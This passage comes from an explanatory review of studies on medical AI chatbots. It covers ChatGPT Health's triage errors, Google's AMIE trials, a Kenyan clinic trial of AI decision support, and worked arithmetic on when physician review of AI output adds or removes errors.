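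However, none of the participants was ill. Someone in pain might try harder or be too frightened to type clearly, and could answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones will probably score higher on tests, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

In a commentary for GPs, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote that chatbots are "not yet ready to replace doctors". The experiment does not quite show this, because it compared chatbots with internet searches and participants' own knowledge, and no participant saw a doctor. The experiment suggests that the chatbots of 2024 neither helped nor hurt the choice of where to seek care for people who would otherwise use a search engine.

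### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people were using it every day, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation. The researchers tested the advice the product gives to the public by entering written cases, and no patients took part.

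They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as blood tests added. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. For each, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

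ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). All 64 concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the product under-triaged none of 128 responses. The 51.6% figure therefore points to a possible weakness with emergencies that develop gradually, rather than a tendency to miss half of all emergencies. One asthma response, for example, identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

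The product also over-triaged 64.8% of the non-urgent cases, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. When a friend or relative offered reassurance in borderline cases, the share of responses that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of these responses stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

The results on suicide risk are harder to excuse. A banner directing people to a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 variations, but in none once the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk.

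OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. But according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI also launched the product to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is triage. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people need such tools because access to care is limited. His team plans to test later versions.

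### Retests with a different form of answer

People don't normally ask a chatbot for a single letter from A to D. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether this requirement affected the results. They ran the 60 original cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. For the asthma and ketoacidosis cases behind the 51.6% figure, the six models gave these results:

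| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| In a patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| In a patient's own style | One of four letters | 20.8% |

The rate tripled between the first row and the third, although the medical facts were the same. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, but the actual advice was usually more urgent. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. Two AI judges had to reduce this advice to one letter, and they often chose the 24–48 hour category.

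An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation improves the models' performance. In that first experiment, which used the researchers' own cases, three of five models sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in at most 24% of attempts when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in all attempts when they could write freely. A retest with the original cases showed the opposite effect, so the researchers withdrew the general claim. They now conclude only that the answer format can change the result in either direction.

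They also question the answers that were treated as correct. One physician who reviewed some of the outputs disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the answers, and Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases. But if the asthma answer is wrong, most of the original errors no longer count as errors.

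About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Nurses on telephone lines also work this way, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a test in which the patient can reply. But conditional advice is safe only if the patient can follow it. In Bean and colleagues' study, about half of the participants who saw a correct suggestion failed to use it, and many people do not own a ketone meter. Until someone tests such advice on real people, neither the 17% nor the 50% is a good estimate of the share of emergencies that a chatbot's users would leave untreated.

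A newer benchmark, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, scored 150 responses per model to written questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among the 50 high-risk responses for each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The choice of model still seems to matter a great deal, although real patients would probably describe their breathing less clearly than the questions did.

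### Patients with a physician watching

The Boston clinic study of AMIE involved real patients, who each saw a clinician within five days of the chat. The physicians who watched the 100 chats stopped none of them. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%.

Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the physicians rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

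*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's own account of the work, attributes this to the context AMIE lacked. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could read the patient's medical record, examine the patient and see how ill they looked, and they knew how their clinic worked. An AI with less information has to keep more possibilities open, which tends to mean more tests. Access to records would probably narrow the gap.

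The clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the visit, so the comparison was not independent. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to read this material, the clinician thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of the quality of the clinicians' plans may therefore be due to AMIE. The study also had no group of patients without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

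The study provides even less evidence about triage, since clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle an emergency with a real patient remains unstudied. Apart from correcting the date of an operation, the supervisors made two remarks to patients, both about urgency. In one case, the supervisor asked about further symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In the other, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

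The supervisors also stayed on the call after every chat to answer questions and correct errors, so no patient left with only AMIE's advice. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE or testing it with odd claims from the internet. Although no chat in 100 was stopped, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%.

The participants were also easier to serve than the clinic's usual patients. They had to speak English, use the clinic's online portal and own a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study, but only 39% of participants were 50 or older. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer, because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and past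 illnesses.

Two patients had to leave the study partway through a chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their appointment record. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern. Under an escalation-only arrangement, sorting patients by the stated reason for their visit would have missed both.

AMIE's confidence would not have been a reliable trigger for escalation either. It rose as each conversation went on, but Brodeur and colleagues found no link between AMIE's confidence and the accuracy of its diagnoses. They note that studies of physicians have found the same. Their analysis was exploratory and included 98 patients, only ten of whom had a final diagnosis missing from AMIE's list, so a weak link could have gone undetected.

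### Google's randomised study in virtual care

A trial with a comparison group could answer some of these questions. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google would run one with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. The researchers plan to recruit consenting patients across the US and randomly assign them to compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice in online care. The study still needed ethics board approval when it was announced.

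The announcement did not state the sample size, the main outcome, or how closely physicians would supervise the AI. These details will determine how much we can learn from the trial about physician involvement. If a physician reviews every answer, the trial will measure the physician and the AI together. If staff screen out emergencies first, as they did in Boston, triage will remain untested. Brodeur and colleagues call for studies without such screening before AI handles any cases autonomously.

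### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

Clinicians kept control of every decision in the Kenyan randomised trial that Ranji cited as evidence that better processes need not lead to better outcomes. The trial took place at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, all run by the company Penda Health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that 103 clinical officers took part and that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

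The researchers randomly gave 52 of the officers a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read their notes during visits. It showed a green signal if it found no problems, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one, along with advice. Officers could accept, change or ignore the advice. The other 51 used the same records system without the tool.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who was seen at one of the clinics with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

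The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

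### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures slightly favour care without AI, but the adjusted figures favour care with it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The trial randomised officers, with an average of about six per clinic, so some clinics ended up with far more AI patients than others. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 1.9% and 13%.

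An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is common | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is rare | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where treatment often fails. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure largely avoids the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic, so it is a better measure of the tool's effect.

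Estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, which fits this explanation. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The adjusted result is also uncertain, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Michigan Public described it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That fairly describes the adjusted figure, but a reader could easily miss that the AI group had eight more failures.

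### Why better notes did not clearly help patients

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. At least some of this may have benefited patients.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many at the pace of the Kenyan trial would take more than three years.

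Notes can also improve more than care does. Officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may have been grading the AI's writing as well as the officers' decisions. The care patients received changed much less. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly either.

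Officers often did not take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that the officer's choice to follow or depart from the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. If the panel was right, much of the tool's potential benefit never reached patients, as with Bean and colleagues' participants. The clinical officers had medical training, so a lack of medical knowledge alone cannot explain why they departed from the advice. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to reconsider a decision.

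The clinics may have had little room for improvement, because Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool could help more where care is worse. The outcome measure may also have missed some of the benefit. For example, a baby with an undiagnosed heart defect could easily recover from his cold and pass the 14-day check without being counted as a treatment failure.

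The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. In the AI group, 14 patients were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the control group. These numbers are too small to establish that the tool is safe.

No physicians treated patients in either group, so the trial cannot show what a physician would have added. It does show that AI advice can fit into a busy clinic staffed by clinical officers without obvious harm, which matters in a region with about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people.

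### Other deployments

Few other deployments have measured patients' health. Penda had earlier studied a nearly identical tool across about 40,000 visits, and Agweyu and colleagues report that the tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. Errors are more closely tied to patients' health than the quality of notes is, but many do no lasting harm. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study in which patients talked to a language model before seeing a specialist. The consultations became more efficient, and care seemed better coordinated. They also cite two chatbots, Alan's in France and Therabot for mental health, where clinicians checked the replies and rarely had to intervene. This is encouraging, but the clinicians could only correct mistakes they noticed.

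## Whether a reviewing physician removes errors or adds them

A physician who reviews an AI's decisions can correct its mistakes, but can also commit an override error by changing a correct decision to a wrong one. Suppose an AI advises the woman with burning urination and a mild fever to get examined today. A physician who has treated dozens of simple bladder infections that month might send her an antibiotic instead and miss the kidney infection the AI had rightly suspected. Emanuel and his coauthors expect override errors to outweigh corrections as AI improves. Whether they do depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the physician corrects, and how many of its correct decisions the physician changes to wrong ones.

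### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, d the share of those errors that the physician corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the physician changes to wrong ones. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − d) is the AI errors that the physician leaves in place and (1 − e)f is the override errors. Review lowers the number of errors only if corrections outnumber override errors, so that e·d > (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives

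e > f/(d + f)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the AI is wrong less often than this, review adds more errors than it removes. For a physician who corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns 4% of its correct decisions, the break-even rate is 0.04/0.54, or 7.4%.

| AI's error rate | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Corrected | Override errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
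| 10% | 100 | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| 7.4% | 74 | 37 | 37 | 74 |
| 3% | 30 | 15 | 39 | 54 |

Physician review removes a net 14 errors when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and adds about 24 when it is wrong in 3%. Review adds errors at the lower error rate because the physician changes 4% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and nearly all of its answers are correct, leaving few errors to fix.

This count treats all errors as equally harmful. But an uncorrected AI error might do ten times the harm of an override error, for example if the AI's errors include missed cases of sepsis and the physician's are mostly needless tests. Review would then reduce harm if 10·e·d > (1 − e)f, and the break-even AI error rate would fall to 0.04/5.04, or 0.8%. At an AI error rate of 3%, review would still add 24 errors per 1,000 cases but reduce total harm by more than a third.

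Override errors can also do more harm than AI errors. A developer may set a triage tool to be cautious, so that most of its errors are needless hospital visits. A physician who overrules it will then mostly be telling people to stay at home, some of whom will be seriously ill. If an override error does ten times the harm of an AI error, the break-even rate rises to 44%, and hardly any tool errs often enough for this physician's review to help.

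A clinic also needs to remeasure d and f periodically, because both can change. As an AI improves, its remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which lowers d. Physicians who have seen it be right 500 times in a row may stop looking closely, which lowers both d and f. If a physician approves everything, d and f are both zero, and review takes time without changing any results.

### Errors that physicians and AI share

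Researchers have measured e many times in the tests of AI working alone. Measuring d and f takes more work because someone has to record what the AI decided, what the physician changed and which of them was right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a simpler count for hospitals to make before adopting an AI. Physicians and the AI would work through the same cases separately, and evaluators would count how often only one of them was wrong and how often both were. The three researchers know of no hospital that has published this count for its own cases.

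In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the AI is wrong in 60, only the physician is wrong in 80, and both are wrong in 15. The AI therefore makes 75 errors and the physician 95. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. The overlap in the example is about twice that, which we would expect if some cases are hard for both.

In the same example, a physician who overruled the AI only when the physician was right would leave 15 errors, while one who always substituted their own judgement would leave 95, which is 20 more than the AI made alone. The result depends on whether physicians can tell when to overrule the AI, which is a different skill from diagnosing patients.

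Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that disagreements go to another clinician who has seen neither answer. In the example, this extra clinician would review at least 140 of the 1,000 cases. This would probably catch more errors than ordinary review, but it would not ease the physician shortage, because a clinician would still have to think through every case.

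The AI may also fail to fix an error that a reviewer notices. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes tests in which a medical AI made an error partway through a case and then received a bare rejection, a structured correction or no response. Bare rejections resolved the error by the next checkpoint in 16–32% of cases, depending on the set of patients, which is hardly better than the 24% resolved without intervention. Structured corrections resolved 67–79%, but a new, potentially harmful problem followed 28–33% of them, compared with 16% when nobody intervened. A reviewer who sends a plan back to the AI therefore has to explain what is wrong with it and then read the new plan as carefully as the old one.

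### Physicians with AI as an adviser

Most of the evidence on physicians working with AI comes from trials in which physicians answered written cases with or without an AI to consult. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when a researcher gave it the cases.

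The physicians wrote their own answers and asked GPT-4 whatever they liked, while the researchers used a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The gap between 76% and 92% therefore does not mean that physicians spoiled 16% of GPT-4's answers. Much of the score also depended on listing evidence, which a language model does readily. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to support AI diagnosis without oversight, partly because clinicians had already chosen and summarised the facts in each case.

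Later trials found smaller gaps:

| Task and arrangement | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Hard journal cases, a medical model from Google | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 answering before the physician | 75% | 85% | 87% |
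| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 answering after the physician | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The management result comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. They asked 92 physicians how they would test, treat and follow up the patients in five cases that had no single right answer. GPT-4 alone did no better than physicians who used it. However, graders gave points for reasonable answers and took none away for bad ones. A long answer could therefore score well even if part of it would have hurt the patient, so the scores would not reflect much of the harm a reviewer might prevent. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it.

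The journal cases come from a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, which *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises. Twenty internists worked on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The percentages are the share of cases in which a list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one. Access to the AI closed half of the gap between the physicians' score and the AI's, compared with about a ninth in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial.

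*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different way of working with the AI could close more of the gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone. It used the same cases and scoring as the diagnostic trial, but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Some of the 70 physicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the others gave their answers first. Both groups scored well above physicians without AI, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. Much of the gap in the diagnostic trial therefore probably came from how physicians used the chatbot, rather than from a fixed inability to benefit from it.

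Whether the physician or the AI answered first made no significant difference to the overall score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better. This counts against the common advice that clinicians should always commit to an answer before looking at the AI's. One likely reason is that the AI copied the physician's diagnoses when it answered second. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. The physicians had pasted their own answers into the prompt, and GPT-4 did not reliably ignore them even when instructed to. A clinic that wants an independent opinion from an AI should keep the physician's view out of the prompt.

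Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, seeing it improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. Researchers rarely report both figures. But these figures measure how often an AI's comments help or mislead a physician, and a physician's corrections to an AI could have quite different effects.

### An adviser's opinion and a draft for approval

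That difference limits how far these trials apply to approval before release, because the physicians in them were taking advice from AI rather than checking its work. In the first trial, physicians who ignored the AI would have fallen back on their own answers, pulling scores towards the physicians' 74%. Under approval before release, a physician who barely reads the AI's draft lets it through, so inattention pulls scores towards the AI's own result. On the same six cases, physicians approving GPT-4's answers would probably have scored well above 76%. The risk of this arrangement is that physicians approve AI mistakes they would never have made alone.

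Research outside medicine has the same limitation but covers many more tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the 106 experiments that Emanuel and his coauthors cite. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because choosing the better scorer after seeing the results favors lucky scores.

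The average also hides a split. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design and AI systems that were equally accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
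| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If this holds in medicine, a physician's review should help most with work that physicians still do better, such as judging how ill a patient looks, and least with work that AI does better. Clinics would then need to decide task by task whether a physician should review the AI's work. But most of the experiments involved work outside medicine, and many of the participants were students or people recruited online.

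The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone, so the shortfall is much less certain than the improvement. In medicine, the evidence is even more limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies and concluded that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

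Practice with feedback might make people better at checking AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in experiments that did. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants also received feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are across studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. Still, a physician who approves messages to patients but never hears what happened to those patients has little chance to learn which of the AI's answers to distrust.

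### When the AI's advice is wrong

Researchers have deliberately given physicians bad AI advice to learn how many of the errors they would catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The leading diagnosis in this group was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for physicians who received unaltered advice.

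The 76.1% includes the three cases with sound advice. If that advice helped as much as it did in the other group, the physicians were right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That would be a rough estimate of d for physicians who work through each case themselves. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the figure was probably lower for physicians who read the bad advice. Someone who approves forty drafts in an hour would probably catch even fewer errors. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

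Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The size of the drop may not carry over to practice, because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers.

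Omissions may be even harder to catch than wrong suggestions. Sánchez also describes a small study in which ten British mammogram readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. The readers found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. This is worrying for chatbots, because omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice. A physician can see at once that a draft prescribes the wrong drug, but nothing in the draft shows that the AI never asked about back pain.

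Showing physicians the AI's reasoning does not necessarily help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave a biased answer, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, even after they had read the model's reasoning. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice hurt physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A senior colleague's confident mistake may therefore be just as dangerous, although a colleague advises far fewer physicians.

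### Loss of unaided skill

Review could also become less effective over time if physicians lose the skills they need for it. The main evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that when 19 experienced endoscopists worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

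This is a large drop, but the study was not randomised, and differences in patients or season might explain part of it. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline lasts. AI does help endoscopists while it is switched on, and in a separate randomised trial it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Deskilling therefore matters most when the AI fails, or when the physician's job is to notice what the AI has missed.

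The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the share of an AI's errors that physicians correct fell by the same proportion, from 50% to 40%, while they still changed 4% of its correct decisions to wrong ones, the break-even error rate would rise from 7.4% to 9.1%. Reviewing an AI that was wrong in 8% of cases would have reduced total errors before the decline but would increase them afterwards. Nobody has yet measured whether physicians' skills decline in this way when they diagnose patients with a chatbot.

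### A trial of approval before release

The closest test of a physician as a checker uses g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), a version of Google's AMIE that Vedadi and colleagues describe. It takes the history but may not tell patients what they have or what to do until a physician approves the advice.

The interview has three phases. AMIE first asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to help tell them apart. For example, it might ask the woman with burning urination whether her back hurts. It then summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, invites questions and explains that a physician will review the conversation. If the woman asks whether she has a kidney infection, AMIE must decline to answer. The separate agent that screens each reply can rewrite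 it up to three times to remove advice.

After the interview, AMIE writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and the proposed plan. The physician reviews this note along with a draft message to the patient.

Vedadi and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 early-career primary care physicians and with a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. All three worked by text under the same ban on giving advice, and actors played the same 60 patients for each. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians then judged the results.

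| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The human groups were at a disadvantage because physicians rarely take a history by typing and are not used to withholding their opinion. The table is stronger evidence that AMIE can prepare a case for review than that it is a better clinician.

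The reviewers still saw a clinically significant reason to edit AMIE's plan in half of the cases, often to add a test or send the patient to more urgent care. But the independent judges found that the edits made the diagnosis worse in 13 of the 60 cases (21.7%) and better in at most four (6.7%). The diagnostic edits did more good than harm only if the average improvement mattered at least three times as much as the average decline.

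In Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI commented on the physicians' work, improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. But both fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024. On tasks at which AI is better than people, people did better with the AI's input than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

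The AMIE result does not prove that review does harm. A good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one, which may partly explain why edits tended to help the human groups' diagnoses. Many edits shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the explanation of its diagnoses, and a judge might mark a note down for this even though the patient would be no worse off. The reviewers improved AMIE's follow-up advice but weakened its choice of tests. They also had no training in the task and could not ask the patient a quick question.

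They were also good at catching invented or misremembered facts. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician who read only the note could not have spotted this, which is a good reason to keep the full transcript with the note.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less of a physician's time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, each physician could serve about 1.7 times as many patients, which is useful but much less than the fivefold increase that three-minute approvals would allow. Reviewers also found the work mentally tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long. A clinic could save more time by asking for shorter notes, or by not having a physician read every case.

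### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

If an AI could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, a physician could review only those. Suppose the AI is wrong in 30 of 1,000 cases, and it marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 20 of the 30 errors. In the cases reviewed, the physician corrects half of the AI's errors but wrongly changes 4% of its correct decisions. In the table, each override error counts as one unit of harm and each uncorrected AI error as ten.

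| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors left | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Review of every case | 1,000 | 54 | 189 |
| Review of 100 uncertain cases, with 20 AI errors | 100 | 23 | 203 |
| Review of 100 cases chosen at random, with 3 AI errors | 100 | 32 | 289 |

Reviewing only the uncertain cases leaves fewer than half as many errors as reviewing everything. Selective review works because the AI is wrong in 20% of the cases the physician sees, far above the break-even rate of 7.4%, and in only about 1% of the rest. Full review still reduces harm slightly more, because 1% is above the break-even rate of 0.8% that applies when AI errors are ten times as serious. But selective review achieves almost nine-tenths of that reduction in harm, and the physician reads only a tenth of the cases. A physician who expects one case in five to contain an error may also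 find it easier to stay alert than one who expects one in 33.

Selective review works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong than when it is right. Developers often aim for calibration, which means, for example, that an AI is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence, but calibration is not enough. An AI that is wrong in 3% of cases and reports 97% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a physician choose which cases to read. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the clinic gets the results in the last row of the table.

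AMIE did not clearly meet this requirement in the small Boston study, where its confidence showed no link to its accuracy. An AI that did not ask about back pain may lack the information that would lower its confidence.

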